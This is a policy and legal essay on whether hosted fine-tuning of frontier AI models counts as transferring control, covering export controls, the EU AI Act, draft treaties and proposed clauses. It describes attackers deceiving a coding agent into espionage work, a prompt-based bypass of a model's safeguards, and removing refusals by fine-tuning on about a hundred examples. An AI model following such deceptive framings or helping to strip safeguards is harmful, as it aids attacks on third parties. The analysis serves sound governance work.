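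The promise also covers help with making or acquiring a weapon, but does not mention help with using one. Training fits the word "manufacture" if the forbidden item is a model without refusals. If the forbidden item is any frontier model, the host had made it before the laboratory opened an account, and the laboratory has acquired only a service. The host's government would then be in breach only if it had helped the laboratory acquire *control*, so the answer still depends on whether fine-tuning access transfers control.

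The phrase "in any way" in Article I is very broad, and the article does not specify whether the helper must know what the recipient intends. A host that tuned a model on harmless customer-service examples and accidentally weakened its refusals might have given forbidden assistance without either side realising it.

Fine-tuning access is better described as assistance than as a transfer of control when the host's filters work and the host monitors what the customer does, because the host has then helped to make a dangerous model without giving up control of it. When the filters are off, it can be both. The nuclear treaty prohibits both, so a drafter who borrows from it does not have to choose between them.

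### Where the nuclear comparison fails

All three tests were made for a weapon that is used once, for everyone to see. A president asked to release a warhead knows what the request means, but a host may receive millions of requests, any of which could be harmful, and could not have a person decide on each one.

Even a person approving each request might make the wrong decision, because misuse of a model can look like ordinary work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told a commercial coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, then gave it an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. By this account, the group deceived the model and did not need to retrain it. A human approver might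 have believed the same story. The approval reading would therefore protect less against misuse of a model than against misuse of a warhead, even if a host could manage to apply it.

A fine-tuned model can also serve many people at once. Shevlane describes outside developers who build applications on a hosted model, which give their own users access to it. A customer could similarly sell access to a model without refusals to people the host has never checked. Article I forbids transferring control "directly, or indirectly", but its drafters did not have to deal with a single weapon that many strangers could use at the same time.

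Models also go out of date much faster than warheads. At the May 2026 hearing in Anthropic's case, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He later wrote for the majority that the department could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber". A government that depends on having the newest model therefore still needs its supplier after it has received a copy. But a group that wants help with one weapon may need only an old copy of the weights.

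## When has a government treated access to a model as an export?

A US export control order made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use the models, even though the weights were not being transferred. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also departed from the department's advice to companies since 2009 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet does not export it.

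### The older American position

US export law covers software and technology as well as goods, including some transfers inside the country. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export to that colleague's home country (a "deemed export").

Cloud computing let customers abroad use a program that never left an American server, which raised the question of whether that use was an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, decided that when a company lets customers run programs on its machines, supplying that computing capacity is a service outside the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) then considered online shops whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*,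 the Bureau concluded that giving a user access to controlled software only in the cloud does not export the software to that user. Lawyers often cite a 2011 opinion alongside these two, but it was about foreign staff who maintain a provider's servers.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that this is odd, because a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on their own hard drive. The objection is fair if the law is meant to stop foreigners from using the software, but less so if it is meant to stop them from keeping it. In terms of the nuclear debate, the bureau had adopted something close to a possession test, under which hosted fine-tuning would not count as an export.

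The government kept to this approach when it first regulated frontier models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "AI Diffusion Rule", which added model weights to the list of controlled items. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It applied to the weights, not to use of the model.

The part of the rule closest to hosted training was a warning sign for cloud companies. According to Faegre Drinker, it applied when an American cloud provider trains an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then transfers the weights to that customer. A fine-tuning host that kept the weights would not have fitted this description.

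The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the bureau told enforcement staff not to apply it. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. So in June 2026 the United States had an unenforced control on model weights and a published position that remote use was not an export.

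### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block the model from responding when a request or an answer looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who were using it to defend computer systems.

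Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got round its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. This one was far broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that it required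 a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic tested other models to judge how serious the bypass was and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but at least one outsider agreed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those that other public models also pose. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody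 in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

The government has not published its evidence, so its side is hard to judge. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services. Both views could be right, since the underlying model was probably dangerous in the wrong hands but this bypass probably did little to give malicious users access to it.

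On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable remained unavailable.

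Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and to notify it of any significant bypass. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

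The only technical repair Anthropic describes was to a classifier, a platform safeguard. The same underlying model needed a licence on Monday but not on Tuesday. Commerce seems to have been willing to let foreigners use the model if it either knew who the users were or was satisfied with the filters. Anthropic's account does not establish that the new classifier was a formal condition, but the order of events makes it likely that the classifier affected the decision.

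The government could also restrict access without using export law. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration.

### Did the law allow it?

According to Mayer Brown, the letter of 12 June gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

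Mayer Brown sees several difficulties with this. One is that it is unclear whether Commerce can control a model, because information counts as "technology" only in relation to some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The 2025 rule had avoided this problem by listing model weights as a controlled item.

The order covered even a Canadian using Fable to summarise a contract. Commerce may still have been trying to control only what the models could produce, such as working attack code. This would fit Rozenshtein's suggestion that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, but it would justify requiring a licence only for dangerous answers.

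The most important objection for hosted fine-tuning is that the letter treated using a model through an API as a "release" of the model, contrary to the bureau's earlier opinions, which were still on its website. Critics can also point to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access, and argue that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

This objection looks strong but not conclusive. An agency can change its interpretation of a law, though a private letter to one company is a poor way to do it. The bill is weaker evidence than it appears, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) claims only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access, so one could argue that it does so implicitly.

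The order's breadth is harder to defend. The military-intelligence regulation is limited to specific countries, while the order applied to people from every country except the United States. Commerce would have needed the emerging-technology ground to justify most of the order, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers so broadly.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement. A week later Commerce withdrew the order, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. No ruling in the case has come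 to light, so whether access to a hosted model can be an export remains open in American law.

### How much of a precedent is it?

For 18 days, a government treated using a model as a transfer of it. Its June order went further than any of the three nuclear tests because it covered all foreign subscribers. Even the participation test, once narrowed to fit AI, left out ordinary subscribers. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the order could also apply to people who had never opened an Anthropic account, such as a foreign employee whose company's software sent requests to Fable in the background.

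Commerce acted after learning that someone could bypass the safeguards. A customer who removes refusals by fine-tuning has also bypassed a safeguard, and more durably than a prompt would. If a bypass can turn access into an export, it is hard to see why using training data to do it should matter.

That inference needs care because nobody in the June case had fine-tuned anything; the Amazon researchers only prompted Fable. Fable also relied heavily on classifiers outside the model, which a fine-tuning customer could not have retrained. And the order covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards from the start and went only to selected partners, so a failure of safeguards can't be the whole explanation. Commerce may have decided that the underlying model was too dangerous for foreigners to use.

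The order also named only one company, which led some people to suspect that the administration was singling out Anthropic, already in dispute with the Department of War. Just Security notes that is-informed letters often precede broader public restrictions, but this one has not led to a published rule on access to models. A treaty negotiator could cite the order as proof that a government can treat access as a transfer, but not as evidence of settled American practice or of a rule that other countries accept.

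### What Congress and Commerce have done since

Two versions of the bill on remote access are before Congress. The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, five months before the Anthropic order. Senators from both parties had introduced a narrower version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December.

| | House version | Senate version |
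|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any item subject to the 2018 Act | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of listed countries, including China |
| Means of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services |
| What Commerce must find | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
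| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The House version could cover hosted fine-tuning, because a foreign customer who tunes a model on an American server reaches it through a network connection from another location. If Commerce can treat the model as an item under the 2018 Act, it would only need to determine that this use could pose a serious risk. The bill does not distinguish between using an item and modifying it, so Commerce could control fine-tuning alone or together with ordinary use.

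The Senate version would probably not cover hosted fine-tuning, even when the customer is the Chinese government. It applies to "infrastructure as a service", which means renting basic computing resources on which customers run software they choose, and a fine-tuning customer can't choose what software to run. The bill is also limited to items on the Commerce Control List, and Commerce has just taken model weights off that list. Commerce could put particular models back, and Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category for items not yet classified elsewhere.

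Neither version is law. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Tang (2026) reported in mid-November, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, that senators were pursuing their own bills. In early December, Senator Jim Banks said that export-control legislation from McCormick and others was "baked into" the annual defence bill. In the remarks quoted in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), he did not specify whether that includes the Remote Access Security Act.

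Commerce has meanwhile found another way to limit remote access, by regulating the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre abroad also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same rule finally repealed most of the January 2025 rule, including its entry for model weights.

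Under the new rule, the licence still applies to a physical object. A foreign customer's online activity matters because it affects whether somebody may export a chip or change its use. Commerce did not repeat its June theory that remote access is itself a release, although it might have had less reason to apply that theory to chips than to a model.

The rule does little about hosted fine-tuning. It applies only above a threshold of computing power set for training and running advanced models, and removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power. It also appears to exclude chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese laboratory that fine-tuned an American model in a Virginia data centre would not need a licence under the rule, and neither would the host.

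## Do current AI laws and draft treaties catch a small modification?

Current AI laws and draft treaties mostly do not catch small modifications. Those covering frontier models usually set their limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. Removing a model's refusals takes far too few operations to reach those limits. One draft treaty would catch this modification, but only because it would ban every other use of the same model too. In EU law, a footnote about who controls the weights may matter more than the numerical limit.

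### The computing behind a hundred examples

There is a simple rule for estimating the computing a training run needs. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how the weights should change:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with a trillion weights on 100 examples of 500 tokens each. Five passes through the data make 250,000 tokens, so the job takes

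6 × 10¹² × 250,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

This is a small amount of computation for an AI data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, the chips would finish the customer's job in about a minute and a half, not counting the time to load the model.

The real figure would probably be lower, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and training an adapter avoids part of the computation. The estimate also assumes a hundred examples, when ten can be enough.

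### Two treaties against superintelligence

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article II of the draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, and names fine-tuning as an example. A customer's fine-tuning job therefore counts as a training run under the draft, even if it uses only 100 examples.

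Article IV then exempts a small modification. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and "post-training" runs, meaning any further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP. They would report runs of 10²² FLOP or more to a new International Superintelligence Agency before starting them, and give its staff the training code and supervised access to the data. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone in a member state could train "without oversight or approval".

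The draft's transfer rules would not catch a small modification either, because they cover chips and chip-making equipment. Under Article VI, the agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to non-members. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes on that article acknowledge that non-members could still use chips in member states remotely. The agency would monitor those chips only for breaches of Article IV. The government laboratory in the earlier worked case could therefore fine-tune a member state's model from abroad without anyone breaking the treaty. The notes suggest that members could later stop non-members from renting chips or using models through an API, but the draft does not require this.

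Article VIII comes closest to the nuclear treaty's promise not to assist. Members may not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, and hosting it counts as assistance. But the article is about research that improves the methods developers use to create frontier models. A customer who runs a standard fine-tuning method on new data does not improve the method, so a host that runs the job is probably not assisting banned research. The agency could widen its definition of restricted research, but it would have to use "research" far more broadly than usual to cover a routine commercial service.

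The agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, has nearly the same definitions and the same three thresholds. It is stricter above 10²² FLOP, where inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve each run in writing. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, it too leaves training free of oversight.

Scher and colleagues set the limits there because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. They argue that governments could not stop people from using those models but could stop them from making large modifications. They chose 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. They would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict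 that.

The gap for small jobs is therefore deliberate. It makes sense in a treaty meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, because removing a model's refusals hardly brings it closer to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say their approach depends on governments stopping that progress before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by being used. After that, governments would have to control use as well as training. The US government was already trying to control use when it restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, although the danger it had in mind may have been well short of catastrophe.

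### A treaty that bans "transfer, possession and use"

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) that states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following appropriate regulations and safeguards.

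The two superintelligence treaties measure the computing used in each training run, so a small fine-tuning job counts as small even on a huge model. Miotti's treaty instead measures the computing needed to develop the system, so a huge model stays above the limit however little a customer adds. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under Miotti's treaty, customers could not lawfully fine-tune it or use it even for everyday tasks.

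| | Draft from *If Anyone Builds It* | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thresholds measure | Each training run | Each training run | The whole system |
| Oversight starts at | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Ban starts at | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| What the transfer rules cover | Chips and chip-making equipment | Chips and chip-making equipment | AI systems above the ban threshold |
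| A 100-example job on a frontier model | Allowed without oversight | Allowed without oversight | Banned, like all other use |

Miotti's treaty is also the only one of the three that bans the transfer of AI systems themselves. It does not define "transfer", but this hardly matters while the treaty also bans use. Governments that wanted to keep their existing AI services, however, would probably delete "use" and "deployment" from the list. They would then have to decide whether fine-tuning access counts as a transfer, and the text would be no more help than the nuclear treaty is.

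Article IV of Miotti's draft requires each state to have an emergency plan for stopping dangerous development or "the proliferation of a dangerous artificial intelligence model", and gives withdrawing API access as an example of stopping proliferation. This implies that a model can proliferate through remote access, without anyone copying the weights. A bracketed example about emergencies is a weak basis for a legal argument, but this reading fits the June order better than the older American position on cloud software.

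### When does a modifier become a provider in the EU?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "providers", the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

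Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission (2025) tried to settle this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation, measured in FLOP, used to train the original.

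Fine-tuning customers often don't know how much compute it took to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead sets the limit for models with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is roughly 2.2 million times the compute used in the 100-example job. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach its limit and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

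If a developer uses ten times as much computing to train a model, a customer can use ten times as much to modify it before becoming a provider. The Commission chose a limit that grows with the original model because training on the same data takes more computing on a larger model, and it did not want to treat people who modify small models more harshly. That is fair to ordinary customers, but nothing suggests that removing a larger model's refusals takes more examples.

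It is not entirely clear how firm the one-third rule is. The guidelines call it "indicative", and the law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes it as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* words it more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

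A regulator could therefore argue that a customer who removed a frontier model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk, whatever the FLOP count. The wording of the general test supports this argument, but another part of the guidelines supports the customer. The Commission bases the systemic-risk category on a model's capabilities, so a provider can't avoid it by citing safeguards. If adding safeguards doesn't take a model out of the category, removing them arguably doesn't create a new systemic risk either. This is a reasonable reply, but the regulator's argument still seems better because the Act is meant to reduce risks and a model without refusals is clearly riskier.

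### The footnote on control

One footnote in the guidelines addresses hosted fine-tuning. A regulator has to decide whether the original provider or the customer modified the model before asking whether the modifier has become a provider. The Commission wants this decided case by case, and suggests that an important factor may be "who has the control over the model's weights", giving fine-tuning through an API as its example.

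This resembles the possession test for nuclear weapons. If the host also developed the model, the regulator could treat the developer as the modifier. The Commission treats any further development by the provider as part of the same model's life, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout. If the regulator treated OpenAI as the modifier, OpenAI would be responsible for what a customer's tuned version of its model can do, and the one-third limit would not apply.

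That is an inference from two passages that the Commission did not explicitly connect, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. The law firm reads the guidelines as implying that below the one-third limit, the original provider remains responsible even if it did not make the modification. The firm notes an exception when a customer markets the modified model under its own name or trademark.

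The footnote is harder to apply when the host did not build the model. When a Microsoft customer tunes Llama, Microsoft has the weights, but Meta is the original provider. Under the Commission's two categories, "original provider" and "downstream actor", Microsoft would seem to be a downstream actor with control of the weights. It would still not become a provider, because the tuning job is far below the limit. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, newer guidance from the AI Office explains how duties can shift depending on the extent of a modification and on "operational control" over the resulting system. That could give hosts some duties, since they have most of the operational control.

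The AI Act would still allow a customer to exceed the limit, but the customer would have to document its changes and training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the customer would also have to notify the Commission and manage the risks of the new version. These duties apply to providers, who place a model on the European market. A foreign laboratory that tuned a model in secret and used it only at home would probably not count as one. The Act regulates products, and the EU did not write it to keep dangerous models from foreign governments.

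### California and New York

The two main American state laws also focus on large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its duties apply to companies that have trained or started to train such a model. Adding 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to somebody else's model does not make a customer one of these companies.

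SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a report before it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. It is debatable whether a customer's fine-tuned version qualifies, since the fine-tuning job is tiny but has a large effect on the model's refusals. Even if it does, this requirement would only make the developer publish information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its duties on large developers. Neither law bans giving a customer fine-tuning access.

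### What a compute limit can detect

The table compares the 100-example job with the limits that apply to modifications rather than whole models. The last column shows how many examples of the same length the customer would need to reach each limit, again assuming five passes and a trillion weights.

| Limit | FLOP | Multiple of the 100-example job | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold in both superintelligence treaties | 10²² | 6,700 | 670,000 |
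| Post-training ban in both superintelligence treaties | 10²³ | 67,000 | 6.7 million |
| EU limit, for an original model of 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 million | 220 million |

Compute limits are better at catching attempts to make a model more capable, because these usually need more data. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on ways of improving finished models, including fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³, so the two superintelligence treaties would require a report on the larger fine-tuning jobs. The EU's one-third limit would miss practically all of them.

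A serious attempt to teach a model dangerous material could stay below the treaties' reporting threshold. On a model with a trillion weights, the 300-million-token attack from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. A customer could also stay below it by splitting a larger job into several smaller runs, because Article IV in both treaties sets limits for each run and does not provide for adding up successive runs on the same model.

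Lowering the thresholds would not solve the problem. In an emergency, both treaties let their technical chief change the thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days without the governing council's agreement. But to catch the 100-example job, the chief would have to cut the reporting threshold to about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A student who trained a new model with a billion weights on 250 million tokens would use as much computing as the customer who removed the refusals from a frontier model. Inspectors would receive many reports about harmless projects and could not tell from the FLOP count which ones mattered.

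FLOP measures how much training someone did, not what the examples contained, whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, or who will use it. Learning these things requires inspecting the data, testing the tuned model and checking the customer, all of which a host can already do. The two superintelligence treaties would put inspectors in the data centres where hosts run their models, and the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would let them rerun declared jobs to check them. But the inspectors would be looking for large training runs, so a 90-second job would give them no reason to look more closely.

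### Regulate the customer, the supplier or neither?

If a compute limit can't identify the dangerous modifications, lawmakers have to decide who should look for them. Williams and colleagues, writing mainly about the EU and Britain, compare three options. Lawmakers could regulate the "downstream" developers who modify models, regulate the "upstream" developers who supply them, or write no new rules and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

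Regulating those who modify models would let a regulator act directly against a dangerous modification, and would make clear to honest companies what they have to do. But a great many people and companies modify models. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms might find the rules too expensive and leave the market or ignore them. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit such rules to people whose modifications are likely to create unacceptable risks, and to cases where regulating them as well as the supplier would make a real difference.

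Relying on existing law would be simplest. Courts could hold a company liable for harm its modified model caused, including kinds of harm no lawmaker had foreseen. But courts mostly act after the harm has happened, which is too late to prevent a biological attack, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a foreign government laboratory.

Williams and colleagues expect that regulating suppliers will be necessary. Suppliers are generally well resourced and able to take effective measures, many already try to limit dangerous modifications, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to supervise. The examples they give of possible duties include:

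- vetting customers before granting them "modification rights", and refusing those based in a rogue state
- watching for training data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and withdrawing access if it appears
- checking whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's safeguards
- leaving a safety margin for the modifications that customers are likely to make
- preventing modifications above a set amount of computing, such as 10% of the original training, or checking them more carefully

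The last of these would miss a small modification for the same reason as the EU's limit, because ten per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is still about 670,000 times the compute of the 100-example job. The others don't depend on the size of the job, and the duty to check for damaged safeguards directly addresses the problem.

They also acknowledge that, under this option, a regulator might be unable to step in when a supplier's measures fail, and a nervous supplier might forbid useful modifications along with dangerous ones. So they recommend voluntary guidance for suppliers and modifiers, and rules for suppliers. They would add narrow duties for modifiers only if modifiers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

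The case for starting with suppliers is even stronger in a treaty than in domestic law, because a member state can inspect and punish a company on its own territory but not a laboratory in a country that never joined. However, "supplier" needs a careful definition. Williams and colleagues list hosting companies such as Microsoft and Amazon separately from developers, and propose their duties for developers. When Microsoft tunes Llama for a customer, a duty that applied only to developers would not cover Microsoft, and would require Meta to vet and monitor a customer it cannot see.

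## Should a non-transfer clause attach to the right to modify?

A clause that covered only the transfer of weights would permit hosted fine-tuning, whatever the customer did to the model. To prevent customers from removing the model's refusals, a treaty would have to restrict modification too. Governments already restrict how buyers can modify missile parts and nuclear fuel. Their experience suggests that a treaty should have both a possession rule and a modification rule, and that the modification rule should depend on how the modified model behaves in tests.

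### Consent rules for missiles and nuclear fuel

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls on missiles, drones and the parts and know-how for making them. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own law and keeps the final decision on every sale. But under the guidelines, if an item could help to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, a member should sell it only after the buyer's government gives assurances that the buyer will not change the stated use, or have the item "modified or replicated", without the supplier government's prior consent. The buyer also needs consent to pass on the item, any replica or any "derivatives".

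A buyer who improves a guidance system is therefore still bound by the promise, even if the buyer calls the result a new product. The same wording in an AI treaty would cover a fine-tuned version of a model as well as the original.

The US State Department collects these assurances from foreign governments. An older Commerce Department page, *Missile Technology Controls Questions and Answers*, warns exporters that obtaining them can take more than 30 days and that the government will generally refuse a licence without them. MTCR members have also agreed to ask the end user where and how it will use the item and, "where possible and if deemed necessary", to secure permission for an inspection after delivery. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before selling something similar to the same buyer.

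American nuclear law has a comparable rule. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions for agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation. One requires the partner country to promise not to enrich or reprocess American material without prior US approval. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. For the most sensitive materials, including plutonium and uranium enriched above 20%, the partner also needs approval before the material is otherwise "altered in form or content". The promise extends to material the partner produces with American fuel or reactors. The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions.

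Neither rule depends on a definition of control. Both apply once the buyer has the item and restrict what the buyer does next, while other rules govern who may have it.

### How well do governments police these promises?

The nuclear promises have been hard to check. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined the 27 cooperation agreements then in force. Partners generally had to report their stocks of American material if asked, but the responsible agencies had not systematically asked. When, in 1992, Congress demanded an account of exported highly enriched uranium, the agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, or less than 7%. They compared inventories every year with only five partners.

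The agreements also gave American officials no specific right to inspect security at foreign sites. Partners let them make 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, and the sites met international security guidelines on only about half of them. GAO recommended that future agreements include a right of access. In 2015 the State Department replied that it had not acted on the recommendation because it did not think partners would accept such a right.

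These findings do not show that any partner broke its promises. According to the Arms Control Association, the Energy Department argued that International Atomic Energy Agency inspections already tracked the material well enough. The department also completed a first inventory of the exported uranium by 2013. Still, for decades the United States held a right of consent without being able to tell whether partners were respecting it.

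A rule requiring consent to modification should be easier to enforce for hosted fine-tuning than for uranium exports, for which it was invented. The model never leaves the host's servers, the customer has to ask for every modification, and the host carries out the work and stores the result.

### Three possible clauses

The clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any treaty or published draft. In them, a "covered model" is one that could seriously help with a catastrophic attack if its refusals were removed. This definition follows a suggestion by Williams and colleagues to exempt modifiers when the developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. Each party would also have to make the companies and people on its territory follow the same rule.

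A clause limited to possession might read:

A non-transfer clause might read, "No party shall transfer a covered model's weights to a recipient that the parties have not approved, or receive such weights without the parties' approval."

A clause that added control, using the concurrent-decision test, might read:

> *Illustration:* No party shall transfer the weights of a covered model, or control over the model, to a recipient that the parties have not approved. A recipient has control if it can obtain, without a decision by the host at the time, answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. An automatic filter counts as such a decision only if it checks for the danger in question.

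A clause on modification might read:

For illustration, a clause could read, "No party shall modify a covered model, or any version derived from it, in a way that weakens its safeguards without the prior consent of the authority named in this treaty."

| Does the clause forbid it? | Possession | Possession or control | Consent to modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Only if a party receives them | Only if a party receives them | No, but it covers later modification by a party |
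| The developer publishes the weights | Yes | Yes | No, but it covers later modification |
| A hosted customer tunes away the refusals, with filters on | No | No, if the filters check for the danger | Yes, unless the authority consents |
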